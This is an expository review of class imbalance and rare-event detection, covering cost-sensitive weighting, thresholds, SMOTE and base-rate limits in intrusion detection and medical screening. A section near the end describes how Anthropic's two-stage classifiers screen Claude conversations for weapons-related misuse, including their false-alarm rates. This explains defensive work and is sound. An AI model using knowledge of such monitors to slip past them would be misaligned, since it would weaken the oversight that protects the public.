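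The exceptions in that study fit the idea that separation between the classes matters. One dataset of network intrusions had about 110 negatives for every positive, yet the model learned both classes at the same pace and did well on new cases because the classes were far apart. Duplicating the rare cases and stopping early raised sensitivity on most datasets, largely in exchange for lower specificity.

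In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) examine how weights change the order in which a network learns to tell classes apart. They trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits apart by step 183. With weights, it had improved evenly on all three distinctions by step 70.

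A proposed explanation comes from a simplified model with a squared loss, in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the labels. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, learning to tell two rare classes apart takes √R times as long as for two common ones, or about three times as long in the digit experiment. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the times equal. Training reaches the same solution with or without these weights, so the benefit depends on stopping early. The theory is less useful for a detector that only has to learn whether something is an attack than for one that must also tell rare kinds of attack apart.

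Other networks never reach a perfect fit because only a small part of them is trainable. In last-layer retraining, an engineer keeps a large network fixed and retrains its final linear layer on a new set of cases, which that layer often can't separate. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, find that weights still work there, but that they have to be larger than the ratio of the class sizes. For bell-shaped classes and a squared loss, they derive the weight that gives both classes the same error rate:

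weight = r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ).

Here r is the number of negatives per positive, π is the prevalence and δ is the number of features divided by the number of training cases. With plenty of data, δ is close to zero and the weight is the usual r. In a simulation with π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the right weight was 7, and using r = 4 instead gave a clearly higher error on the rare class.

The formula works only when δ is less than 2π, which means the number of features must be less than twice the number of positives. In the running example, with 100 attacks among 100,000 events, a final layer with 100 features would need a weight of 1,997 instead of 999. With 200 features or more, no weight would be large enough to make the error rates equal.

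The practical tests used photographs of faces, 21% of them with straight hair, and images of trucks and aeroplanes, 9% of them aeroplanes. The best weight on the rare class rose when there were fewer cases for retraining, as the formula predicts, although Stromberg and colleagues had to use an effective number of features instead of the actual number. The theory also contradicts Byrd and Lipton's preference for deletion. Cutting the common class down to the size of the rare one divides δ by 2π, which makes δ 500 times as large in the running example, and both classes then have higher error rates than with the right weight.

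## The case that rarity limits every detector

Thresholds, class weights and margins all change which events a detector flags. They can't help when an attack and an ordinary event look the same in the data, because the detector must then flag both or neither. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Severe Class Imbalance*, argue that this overlap is the real obstacle when positives are very rare, and that better algorithms will not remove it.

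### How much of the cost a detector removes

Drummond and Holte score a detector by the percentage it cuts from the misclassification cost of the lower-cost trivial classifier, one that always predicts the same class. If always predicting the common class is wrong 1% of the time, a detector with a 0.4% error rate removes 60% of the errors. When the classes are balanced, a trivial classifier is wrong half the time, so a detector with a 20% error rate would score equally well.

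When never raising an alarm is the cheaper trivial classifier, the reduction is

sensitivity − (1 − specificity) · (1 − π) / (π · ρ).

The last fraction, the effective imbalance, is the number of negatives per positive divided by the cost ratio ρ. In the running example, it is 999:1 if both errors cost the same and about 10:1 at ρ = 100. Detector B's reduction at ρ = 100 is 0.90 − 0.01 × 9.99 = 0.80.

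Drummond and Holte then asked what the best possible detector could achieve. They assumed that the two classes follow normal distributions of equal width, and they set the threshold at the cost-optimal point for each degree of imbalance. For a pair of classes with a 10% error rate when balanced, they report a reduction of 0.5 at about 10:1 and 0.25 at about 50:1. Calculating the values directly gives similar figures and shows how the benefit disappears:

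| Effective imbalance | Attacks caught | Ordinary events flagged | Share of cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 10:1 | 65% | 1.5% | 0.50 |
| 50:1 | 40% | 0.25% | 0.28 |
| 100:1 | 30% | 0.10% | 0.20 |
| 1,000:1 | 8% | 0.0035% | 0.04 |

As the imbalance grows, the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms from outweighing correct detections, so the detector misses most of the attacks. No loss function can improve on these figures, because the calculation already uses the true probabilities. Two pairs of classes that overlapped more, with reductions of 0.5 and 0.2 when balanced, had almost no advantage left at an imbalance of about 20:1.

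### Pure regions and fat tails

The normal distribution is not the worst case. Drummond and Holte give a small example with a single feature that has three values, called high, medium and low here. They compare two ways of distributing 200 positives and 200 negatives:

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives, separate version | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Negatives, separate version | 0 | 100 | 100 |
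| Positives, mixed version | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| Negatives, mixed version | 20 | 60 | 120 |

The best classifier makes 100 errors in 400 cases in either version. Suppose that negatives become six times as common. In the separate version, the cases with the high value are still all positive, so flagging them catches half of the positives with no false alarms and halves the number of errors. In the mixed version, 120 positives and 120 negatives now have the high value. Flagging them adds as many errors as it removes, so the best detector is no better than one that never raises an alarm.

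The limit depends on the most suspicious kind of event. In the mixed version, the high value is six times as common among positives as among negatives, so the benefit runs out at an effective imbalance of 6:1. With normal distributions this ratio keeps growing further out in the tail, and a small benefit always remains. With fatter tails it can level off. For the double exponential distribution, Drummond and Holte found no benefit left at about 8:1, although the best detector removed 0.6 of the cost when the classes were balanced. (An exact calculation puts the limit slightly lower, at 6.25:1.)

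Practical learners do worse than these ideal ones. The nearest-neighbour method gives each case the label of the most similar training case, so it sometimes flags events that are probably harmless. Even for well-separated, normally distributed classes, its cost reduction fell from 0.8 when the classes were balanced to 0.1 at 50:1, and beyond 100:1 its misclassification cost was higher than the trivial classifier's.

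The evidence from real data is thinner. In an informal test, Drummond and Holte ran C4.5 on ten public datasets and looked for leaves that contained only one class. Six datasets had very few such leaves, and three had large pure or nearly pure leaves only for the common class. In the tenth, a set of chess positions, pure leaves covered almost all the data, and the error rate stayed very low even under extreme imbalance. But a mixed leaf doesn't prove that the classes overlap. The tree had to keep at least ten cases in each leaf, so it may have stopped splitting too early, or the data may have lacked a feature that would separate the classes.

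### The precision an alarm needs

A simpler test tells whether a particular detector is worth running at all. Compared with never raising an alarm, each attack caught saves ρ and each false alarm costs 1. The detector is therefore better when

ρ · TP > FP.

Dividing both sides by the total number of alarms gives ρ · precision > 1 − precision, or

precision > 1 / (1 + ρ) = t*.

The alarms as a group must therefore pass the same test as a single event. Written in terms of the detector's two rates, the condition is

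sensitivity / (1 − specificity) > (1 − π) / (π · ρ).

The left side describes how well the detector separates the classes, and the right side is the effective imbalance. For B, whose precision is 8.3%, both conditions give a break-even cost ratio of 11.1, the same as the earlier comparison of total costs.

Suppose that attacks become ten times rarer, so that 100,000 events contain only 10. B still catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary events, so it catches 9 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision falls to 0.9%, and ρ must now exceed 111 for B to cost less than never raising an alarm. At ρ = 100, B costs 1,100, compared with 1,000 for raising no alarms.

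B may still be useful with a new threshold, since its current one suited the old prevalence. If its scores for attacks and for ordinary events follow normal distributions of equal width, a higher threshold would catch 70% of attacks and flag 0.1% of ordinary events. The cost would then be about 400, a reduction of 0.60. A detector that uses correct probabilities and the right threshold never has a higher cost than the better trivial classifier, since it can always flag nothing, but rarity limits how much it can reduce that cost.

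### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

The classic statement of the problem, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), comes from computer security. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People who expect a much higher figure are ignoring the base rate, which is how rare the disease is.

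Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. Each day it produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two attempted intrusions, which affect ten records each. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, so the prevalence of intrusions is 2 in 100,000. The installation has one security officer, who probably has other duties.

| Intrusions caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
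|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

A higher false-alarm rate sharply lowers a detector's precision, while catching fewer intrusions hardly changes it. Axelsson concludes that a useful detector needs a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 100,000. He expects the problem to grow because faster computers will produce more log records without a matching rise in intrusions.

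Few detectors of the time came near that standard. In published tests, all the anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Several systems would have had a precision between 0.15% and 15%. Three detectors came close, including the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency. Axelsson suspected that this evaluation overstated its detectors' performance, because the harmless traffic seemed to vary too little between training and testing.

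The argument depends on requiring about half of all alarms to be real, which by the precision condition means setting ρ = 1, so that a missed intrusion costs the same as a false alarm. Few security officers would accept that ratio. The detector in the last row of the table costs less than never raising an alarm once ρ exceeds 50, and at ρ = 100 it halves the cost.

Axelsson demands high precision because people stop trusting a device that is usually wrong. The evidence came from studies of plant operators, since nobody had run such experiments in computer security. The cost formula assumes that someone investigates every alarm properly, but an officer who distrusts the detector may not. If the officer glances at all 102 alarms and overlooks one of the two real ones, they still spend time on 100 false alarms but stop only one intrusion, so the break-even ratio doubles from 50 to 100.

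When hackers are a tiny share of users, acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes response policies based on waiting times.

### One early cancer per hundred images

The RARE25 challenge, a recent medical competition, asked teams to detect early growths in single images of Barrett's oesophagus and tested their detectors at a realistic prevalence. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that develops with chronic reflux and raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies so that doctors can find early growths, but well under 1% progress to cancer each year. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

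The organisers released 3,095 training images, of which 158 showed early cancer or its precursors. They kept a separate test set of 23,176 images without such growths and 3,232 with them. To imitate routine practice, they drew 1,000 samples from it, each containing all the negatives and one positive for every 100 negatives. The main score was precision at the threshold where a system catches 90% of the positives.

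Eleven teams completed the final test. The winner combined 40 models and adjusted their scores for the expected 100:1 ratio, but its median precision was only 3.5%, compared with 1% for flagging every image. On the full test set, where positives made up 12% of the images, its precision was 32%. It also ranked images well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.920, where 1 is perfect.

In a typical sample, the winning system would catch about 209 of 232 positives and flag roughly 5,750 images without a growth, a quarter of the negatives. The low precision therefore comes from both rarity and overlap. With the same sensitivity, the system would have to flag fewer than 1% of the negatives for half its alarms to be correct.

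The teams tried many of the remedies that advocates of cost-sensitive training recommend, including class weights, oversampling, logit adjustment and losses that emphasise difficult cases. The winner also trained some of its models on a loss designed for the competition's main score. No team got above 4%. In the examples that Jaspers and colleagues show, every team caught the obvious growths but most struggled with the faintest ones, as one would expect if the classes overlap.

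Still, the competition can't show that 4% is the limit. The teams had only 158 positives to learn from, and the training images came from two hospitals while the validation and test images came from twelve. The second-place team's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.946 in cross-validation to 0.771 on a separate set of images, so differences between hospitals probably explain part of the poor performance. Jaspers and colleagues also note that nobody tried training a model only on normal tissue and flagging anything that departs from it.

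A detector with a precision of 3.5% can still be useful. By the precision condition, using the winning system is better than never raising an alarm if missing a growth is more than about 28 times as bad as a false alarm. Many doctors would accept that ratio, since a false alarm may only mean a second look. But a doctor examines the images anyway, so the system adds value only when it catches something the doctor would have missed. If doctors miss one growth in five and the system catches those as often as the others, the break-even ratio rises to about 138. If doctors and the system tend to miss the same faint growths, the ratio is even higher.

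### Screening for misuse of an AI model

Much lower false-alarm rates are possible in practice. Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude AI models for dangerous requests, particularly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that over a month of real traffic to one model, the latest system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the previous system. The associated paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on production traffic. The two rates are almost the same if nearly all queries are harmless.

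This rate is one-twentieth of detector B's but 50 times what Axelsson's imagined installation could tolerate. Suppose that one query in 100,000 is a real attempt at misuse and that the system catches every attempt. A million queries would then contain 10 attempts and produce about 500 wrong refusals, a precision of 2%. If attempts were a hundred times rarer, precision would be about 0.02%, and the system would be justified only if missing an attempt were at least 5,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Missing an attempt to get help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people seems worse than that.

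### Raising the stakes or redefining the classes

The cost ratio is the most direct answer to the argument from rarity, and Drummond and Holte accept it in principle. One of them worked on detecting failing train wheels, where a missed failure can cause a major accident. But they warn that offsetting a class ratio of 100:1 takes a cost ratio of similar size, and that users must then tolerate many false alarms. A team also can't raise ρ just to make its detector look useful, because ρ has to reflect the actual harm.

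A team can often reduce the harm of a false alarm. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, the safeguards passed flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Halving the harm of a false alarm doubles ρ, just as doubling the harm of a miss does.

In biology, the launch version came close to the other trivial classifier, which flags everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, despite the many false positives, because misuse could be catastrophic. By August it had rewritten the rules that separate harmful from harmless requests and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Flagging fewer requests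 could mean more misses, but Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm.

Rewriting those rules resembles Drummond and Holte's main recommendation, to reconsider how the classes are defined before trying other algorithms. For trains, they suggest predicting which car has a failing wheel instead of which wheel will fail. A car has eight wheels, so if one wheel in 10,000 is failing, about one car in 1,250 has a failing wheel. This makes the rare class eight times as common, and the railway may lose little by inspecting the whole car. For similar reasons, they think earlier work on telephone fraud may have benefited from classifying days of phone use instead of single calls.

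Grouping records raises the prevalence only when the positives are scattered across groups. Grouping log records in tens, as Axelsson does, leaves the prevalence at 2 in 100,000, because all ten records of an intrusion fall into the same group.

### A second look at the alarms

A second review stage can also raise precision. Suppose attacks number 10 in 100,000, and a reviewer of B's alarms keeps 95% of the real attacks and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. About 8.6 real attacks and 100 false alarms remain. Precision rises from 0.9% to 7.9%, and the break-even ratio falls from 111 to about 12, not counting the cost of reviewing about 1,000 alarms.

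Anthropic's screening system works in two stages. A classifier that uses very little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Anthropic points out that the first classifier can tolerate more false positives because its alarms do not lead directly to refusals.

The second stage helps most when it has information the first one lacked. A separate Anthropic classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of the harmful examples in a synthetic test and raised no false alarms. The test had only a few hundred examples, too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms in 300 harmless examples, the true rate could still be 1%. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A later step that analyses several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless,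 because the extra context made their purpose clear.

A second stage helps less when it uses mostly the same information as the first. Bulgakov and Turchin used a language model to predict cardiac arrests from hospital notes, then trained a small network to correct its conclusions using the same notes and the model's written reasoning. About 2.3% of the patients had an arrest. On the test set, the correction reduced false alarms from about 440 to 367, and the number of arrests caught stayed at 17 out of 40. Precision rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%. They chose the correction threshold that gave the best result on the test set, so the improvement may be smaller on new patients.

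Their formula for the saving, as a share of the cost of making no predictions, is

sensitivity · (e − k / precision),

where k is the cost of a preventive intervention divided by the cost of an arrest, and e is the probability that the intervention works. The saving is positive when precision exceeds k/e, which is the cost threshold t* for these costs. With k = 0.02 and an intervention that always works, the correction raised the saving from 19.5% to 23.2%. Treating every patient would have saved about 13%. If the intervention prevented fewer than about 45% of the arrests it was meant to stop, even the corrected system would cost more than making no predictions at all.

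## Does weighting improve what a model learns? The experiments

Overlap between the classes limits how well any detector can perform, but most detectors fall short of that limit, and weighting might bring them closer to it. Elkan expected weighting to change little except the alarm threshold. Advocates of cost-sensitive training think a model trained with the costs will also be better at separating attacks from ordinary events in hard cases.

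Giving attacks more weight also lowers the effective threshold, so a weighted model may seem better than an ordinary one with a threshold of 0.5 even if it hasn't learned more. To find out whether it has, experimenters have to adjust both models to the same costs before comparing them, and many don't.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues made that adjustment and found that weighting had made their models worse. They explain this by dividing a classifier's work into two tasks, learning how probable each class is for a given case and using those probabilities to choose an output that suits the costs. Engineers add class weights to help with choosing, but the weights also change the gradient used in training, so they affect learning too.

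With class weights, the best output for class y is its weighted probability after rescaling,

w_y · q_y / Σ w · q,

where q is a class's true probability, w is its weight and the sum runs over all the classes. With two classes and a weight of 99 on the positive one, a true probability of 1% calls for an output of 50%. For true probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, the best outputs are 92%, 99% and 99.9%.

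These outputs lead to the right decisions when the cost ratio is 99. But they are nearly the same over most of the range, and Autor and colleagues argue that this reduces the reward for learning. If a model outputs 99% for every doubtful X-ray, each output is already close to the best one, so the model gains little by learning to distinguish X-rays with a 20% chance of showing pneumonia from those with an 80% chance. If only one class had any weight, the best output would always be 100% for that class, and there would be no reward for learning.

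How much this matters depends on where the cases lie. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the curvature of the weighted loss shows that a weight of ρ on positives multiplies the reward for a small gain in knowledge by

ρ / (1 + (ρ − 1) · q)

for cases with probability q. The factor is close to ρ for cases that are almost certainly negative and close to 1 for cases that are almost certainly positive, so weighting shifts the reward towards low probabilities. Suppose that 1% of cases are positive, and rescale the weighted loss so that a model that knows only this base rate has the same loss with and without weights. Two discoveries would then lower the average loss on the cases concerned by these amounts:

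| Discovery | No weights | Weight of 99 on positives |
|---|---|---|
| A group at 50% is half 20% cases and half 80% cases | 0.193 | 0.017 |
| A group at 1% is half 0.1% cases and half 1.9% cases | 0.005 | 0.012 |

Weighting removes more than 90% of the reward for the discovery about the 50% group. With a threshold of 1%, though, that discovery would not change any decision, since a detector should flag both 20% and 80% cases. The discovery about the 1% group would spare half of that group an alarm, and weighting more than doubles the reward for it, as advocates of cost-sensitive training hope. Autor and colleagues grant that the incentive to learn is stronger at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training could conceivably be best where the initial learning is very easy. Most network events have a probability of attack near zero, so the theory alone does not predict that weighting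 will harm an attack detector.

### Chest X-rays, cats and maple trees

For their main experiment, Autor and colleagues used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with either one of fourteen diseases or "no finding". They trained a 121-layer neural network with one disease weighted 99 times as heavily as every other class, and repeated this for four diseases. They also fine-tuned an image model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 equally common classes. They gave the extra weight to the hardest class in each, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

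Autor and colleagues trained each network five times with the weights and five times without. They then applied the formula for weighted predictions to the outputs of the unweighted networks, so that both sets of predictions reflected the same weights. They compared the weighted loss on test images and the classification utility, which counts a correct answer on the emphasised class 99 times as much as one on any other class. The table shows how much better the unweighted networks did after the adjustment.

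| Emphasised class | Share of training images | Reduction in weighted loss | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Infiltration | 10.5% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Cats, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 27% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 15% | 0.9% |

On average, weighted training never did better on either measure. In a further test that weighted every disease in inverse proportion to its frequency, the adjusted networks again did better, with 3.7% lower weighted loss and 4.0% higher utility.

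The two measures differ because better probabilities often leave the labels unchanged. The loss for cats fell from 0.033 to 0.024, a large percentage drop but a small absolute one, while utility rose only from 0.988 to 0.989. For cardiomegaly and infiltration, leaving the weights out of training would have made the decisions neither better nor worse.

The gain in utility for pneumonia is based on few cases. The test set was a fifth of the images and included only about 55 with pneumonia, each counting as much as 99 others. Autor and colleagues also report every run at the stage of training where it did best on the test images, which makes both methods look better than they are. This can't explain the ranking for pneumonia, because the unweighted networks had the lower weighted loss at every stage.

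Besides weaker incentives, another possible cause is that weighting may make training noisier. Only about 190 of the roughly 64,000 training images showed pneumonia, and giving each of those a weight of 99 makes the result depend heavily on them. A common rule of thumb divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. By that measure, the weighted sample is worth only about 3,500 equally weighted images.

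Autor and colleagues consider a similar explanation, based on the statistical result that unweighted estimates are more precise under certain conditions. They reject it because the unweighted networks did worse than the weighted ones before the adjustment. But the unadjusted outputs estimated the true probabilities, and the test gave better scores to inflated ones, so the unweighted networks would have done badly however much they had learned.

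An attack detector has only two classes, and the most relevant evidence for that case is a brief remark in an appendix. Earlier work by three of the four authors compared pneumonia with everything else and found a statistically significant but economically small effect. Autor and colleagues infer that weighting does more harm as the problem becomes more complex. Their evidence suggests that weighting brings no benefit and does little harm when there are two classes.

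### SMOTE and a test on 45 tasks

Another way to give the rare class more influence is to create artificial examples of it. The best-known method is SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), which Chawla and colleagues proposed in 2002. It picks a rare case, finds its nearest neighbours among the other rare cases, and places a new case at a random point on the line between it and one of those neighbours. If one attack has 8 failed logins and lasts 10 seconds, and a neighbour has 12 and lasts 30 seconds, the point a quarter of the way to the neighbour is an artificial attack with 9 failed logins that lasts 15 seconds. The new cases vary more than plain duplicates, so a model is less likely to memorise them. But the method assumes that any point between two neighbouring attacks is also an attack.

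Musayev compared SMOTE, class weights and threshold tuning on 45 two-class tasks, using logistic regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a small neural network. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Musayev trained each model in three ways: as usual, with class weights in inverse proportion to class size, and with SMOTE. Musayev split each task into training and test cases in three different ways, for a total of 2,025 model fits. All the models had their thresholds tuned on cases set aside for the purpose, so the comparison can show what weights and SMOTE add to a good threshold.

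The measure was F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. Compared with ordinary training and a threshold of 0.5, tuning the threshold alone raised F1 by 0.059 on average. Class weights with a tuned threshold raised it by 0.055, and SMOTE with a tuned threshold by 0.076. This looks like a win for SMOTE, but the results for each model show that the neural network accounts for all of its lead:

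| Model | Tuned threshold | SMOTE and tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

For the other three models, SMOTE did worse than tuning the threshold alone. The average for class weights leaves out the neural network, whose software did not support them. On the three remaining models, tuning the threshold alone gained 0.067 on average, compared with 0.055 for class weights and 0.044 for SMOTE. Changing the training therefore did slightly worse than tuning the threshold alone, which supports Elkan's advice.

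The network is a real exception. Musayev's networks used early stopping, and since networks tend to fit the rare class last, training may have stopped before they learned it. If so, SMOTE would help by making them learn it earlier. Class weights might have had the same effect, but the study could not test this.

### A random forest that needed no help

Musayev also ran these models on the card-fraud data, where the random forest did best unmodified, with a threshold of 0.5. Tuning the threshold lowered its F1 by 0.002, class weights by 0.017, and SMOTE by 0.023. Across the 45 tasks, however, random forests gained more from threshold tuning than any other model, so someone who saw only the card-fraud data could have wrongly concluded that they never need it. Musayev's text puts their lead over the next model at 44 F1 points, but the gains in the tables are 0.101 and 0.057, a difference of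 0.044, or about 4 points.

The other three models gained about as much on the card data as on the 45 tasks. Musayev attributes the forest's reversal to the extreme rarity of fraud in the card data, which has 577 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one. Across the 45 tasks, the benefit of tuning peaked at 0.120 where there were 15 to 40 negatives per positive, and fell to 0.045 where there were more than 100. Musayev suggests that with so few positives, a threshold that works well on the validation cases may work badly on new ones. But this should have affected all four models, and only the forest's result reversed.

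Chance alone may explain a gain of zero on one dataset. The forest's gains on the 45 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.134, so zero is less than one standard deviation below the average. The result still supports Musayev's main warning that one dataset can't show whether a model needs correction for imbalance.

Musayev also expected threshold tuning to help most where a model's probabilities were badly calibrated, but found almost no correlation between miscalibration and the gain from tuning (−0.087). This is not very surprising, because the threshold that maximises F1 is usually below 0.5 even for a perfectly calibrated model, so tuning can help there too.

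The 45 tasks are a limited sample. Thirty are synthetic, and the other fifteen come from only three sources, which cover handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine. None has more than 178 negatives per positive, far fewer than the 999 in the network example. Musayev also tuned and scored everything by F1, and acknowledges that realistic costs might change which method looks best.

### Comparisons that tune only one side

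In *Balancing the Scales*, Abdelhamid and Desai (2024) tested the same three remedies on more varied real data, running 9,000 experiments across 30 datasets and 15 kinds of model. The rare class made up 1% to 15% of the cases. Average F1 was 0.556 with no remedy, 0.594 with class weights, 0.605 with SMOTE and 0.617 with a tuned threshold. Tuning the threshold was best for 10 of the 15 models, but for only 12 of the 30 datasets.

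However, the weighted and SMOTE models kept a threshold of 0.5, so these scores cannot show whether weights or SMOTE would have helped if the threshold had also been tuned. The area under the ROC curve is better evidence on learning because it depends only on how a model ranks the cases. It was 0.865 with no remedy, 0.866 with class weights and 0.864 with SMOTE, so on average neither remedy made the models noticeably better at telling the classes apart.

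The F1 scores still show that class weights work very differently from model to model:

| Model | No remedy | Class weights | SMOTE | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.452 | 0.557 | 0.513 | 0.563 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.568 | 0.651 | 0.638 | 0.653 |
| Random forest | 0.576 | 0.573 | 0.632 | 0.643 |
| Deep neural network | 0.534 | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.618 |
| Single decision tree | 0.586 | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.582 |

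Class weights worked almost as well as a tuned threshold for logistic regression and CatBoost, as Elkan's theorems would suggest, but did nothing for random forests and neural networks. These last two can often fit every training case, so the weights may have lost their effect. SMOTE did help them, perhaps because the cases it adds can move the decision boundary. Nothing helped the single decision tree. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf contains only one class gives only scores of 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those values doesn't change its decisions.

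A large recent benchmark seems to favour weighting much more strongly. Liu and Luo (2026), in *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, tested more than 40 methods on 57 datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets and databases. On the 34 two-class datasets, XGBoost, another method based on boosted trees, had an average F1 of 60.9 out of 100, which rose to 73.0 with weighted cross-entropy. On the 23 datasets with three or more classes, the average was 74.6 with or without weighting.

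The benchmark did not compare weighting with threshold tuning on plain XGBoost, so it can't show that weighting improved what the model learned. The gain of 12 points may come mostly from a better threshold. Liu and Luo tried weights of only 2, 3 and 5, which for a model with accurate probabilities have the same effect as lowering the threshold from 50% to 33%, 25% or 17%. When Abdelhamid and Desai tested XGBoost on other data, class weights raised F1 only from 0.619 to 0.627, while a tuned threshold raised it to 0.637. Differences in the datasets and in how the two teams set up XGBoost probably account for some of the contrast.

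The best method also depends on the measure. Liu and Luo scored the methods by the G-mean as well, which combines sensitivity and specificity. UnderBagging ranked first by the G-mean but 28th by F1. It trains many models on subsets of the data with most of the common cases removed, then combines their predictions. A method like this tends to raise many false alarms, which lower precision, and therefore F1, far more than specificity. Neither measure uses the cost ratio of an actual application, so a security team can't tell from either ranking which method would have the lowest cost.

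### When costs vary from case to case

Weighting has a clearer purpose when the cost of an error varies from case to case and is unknown at the time of the decision. Calculating a threshold would require an estimate of that cost, whereas a weighted model might learn which kinds of case have high error costs.

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, tested this on four real datasets. In one, several people had judged whether online comments were toxic. Kang and Mussmann treated a wrong label as a minor error if the judges had split six to four and as a serious one if they had all agreed. For blood pressure, the cost of an error was the reading's distance from the official threshold for hypertension. They scored each model by the cost of its errors as a share of the total possible cost. One model mislabelled 5.3% of the comments but incurred only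 1.8% of the possible cost, because most of its errors were on comments that had divided the judges.

They then compared ordinary training with several methods that used the costs. The table shows the percentage of the cost incurred, so lower is better.

| Data | Ordinary training | Weighted by cost | Elkan's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1.76 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| High blood pressure | 14.83 | 14.46 | 15.29 |
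| Injured turkeys | 4.16 | 3.55 | 3.67 |
| Wild or cultivated plants | 10.39 | 11.08 | 10.38 |
| Synthetic | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

No method that used the costs consistently beat ordinary training. Weighting reduced the cost on the turkey photographs by about 15% and raised it on the plant photographs by about 7%, but results varied enough across ten runs that both changes are uncertain. Focal loss, which gives less weight to cases the model already classifies confidently, did far worse at its stronger settings and ended up predicting only one class. Kang and Mussmann point out that the cases the model classified confidently here were often the clear-cut ones, which had the highest costs for errors.

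Weighting helped most clearly on the synthetic data, which Kang and Mussmann had built so that the features almost determined the costs. They suggest that weighting helps to the extent that a model can predict the costs from the features. The results on the plant photographs give this some support. Weighting raised the cost when they kept a ready-made image network fixed and trained only a linear model on its outputs. When they retrained the whole network, which could then learn features related to the costs, weighting reduced the cost from 9.34% to 8.77%.

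This result doesn't fit the argument that weighting by cost helps most when a model is too simple to be right everywhere. Weighting made the simpler linear model worse and helped the more flexible network. The result doesn't refute the argument, because it comes from only one dataset and the costs were based on an AI model's confidence ratings rather than measured harm. But none of the comparisons with real data clearly supports the argument either.

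### What rebalancing does to the probabilities

Rebalancing can make predicted probabilities less accurate, even where it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. Doctors often need the probability itself, for example to decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured the effect using data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, 20% of which were malignant. They fitted logistic regression to the original data and to data rebalanced by deleting benign cases, duplicating malignant ones, or applying SMOTE.

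All the models ranked the women about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.79 to 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary model caught only 31% of the malignant tumours, with a specificity of 96%. Either rebalancing or lowering the ordinary model's threshold to 19%, the share of malignant cases in the training data, raised sensitivity to between 69% and 75% and reduced specificity to between 74% and 78%.

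But the rebalanced models greatly overestimated the risk. The training data had 2,177 benign tumours and 518 malignant ones, so balancing the classes should multiply the odds of malignancy by 4.2. A woman with a true risk of 20% would get an estimate of about 51%. This is an error of 1.44 on the logarithmic scale that van den Goorbergh and colleagues used, which is within the range of 1.32 to 1.50 that they measured. At a referral threshold of 30% or more, using the rebalanced models was worse than referring nobody.

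They also ran simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and prevalence. In those with 1% positives, rebalancing never improved the median area under the ROC curve, and deleting cases from the common class often reduced it. But the simulations favour ordinary training, because a logistic formula generated the data and the fitted models had the same form. They cannot show how rebalancing would affect a model whose form does not match the data.

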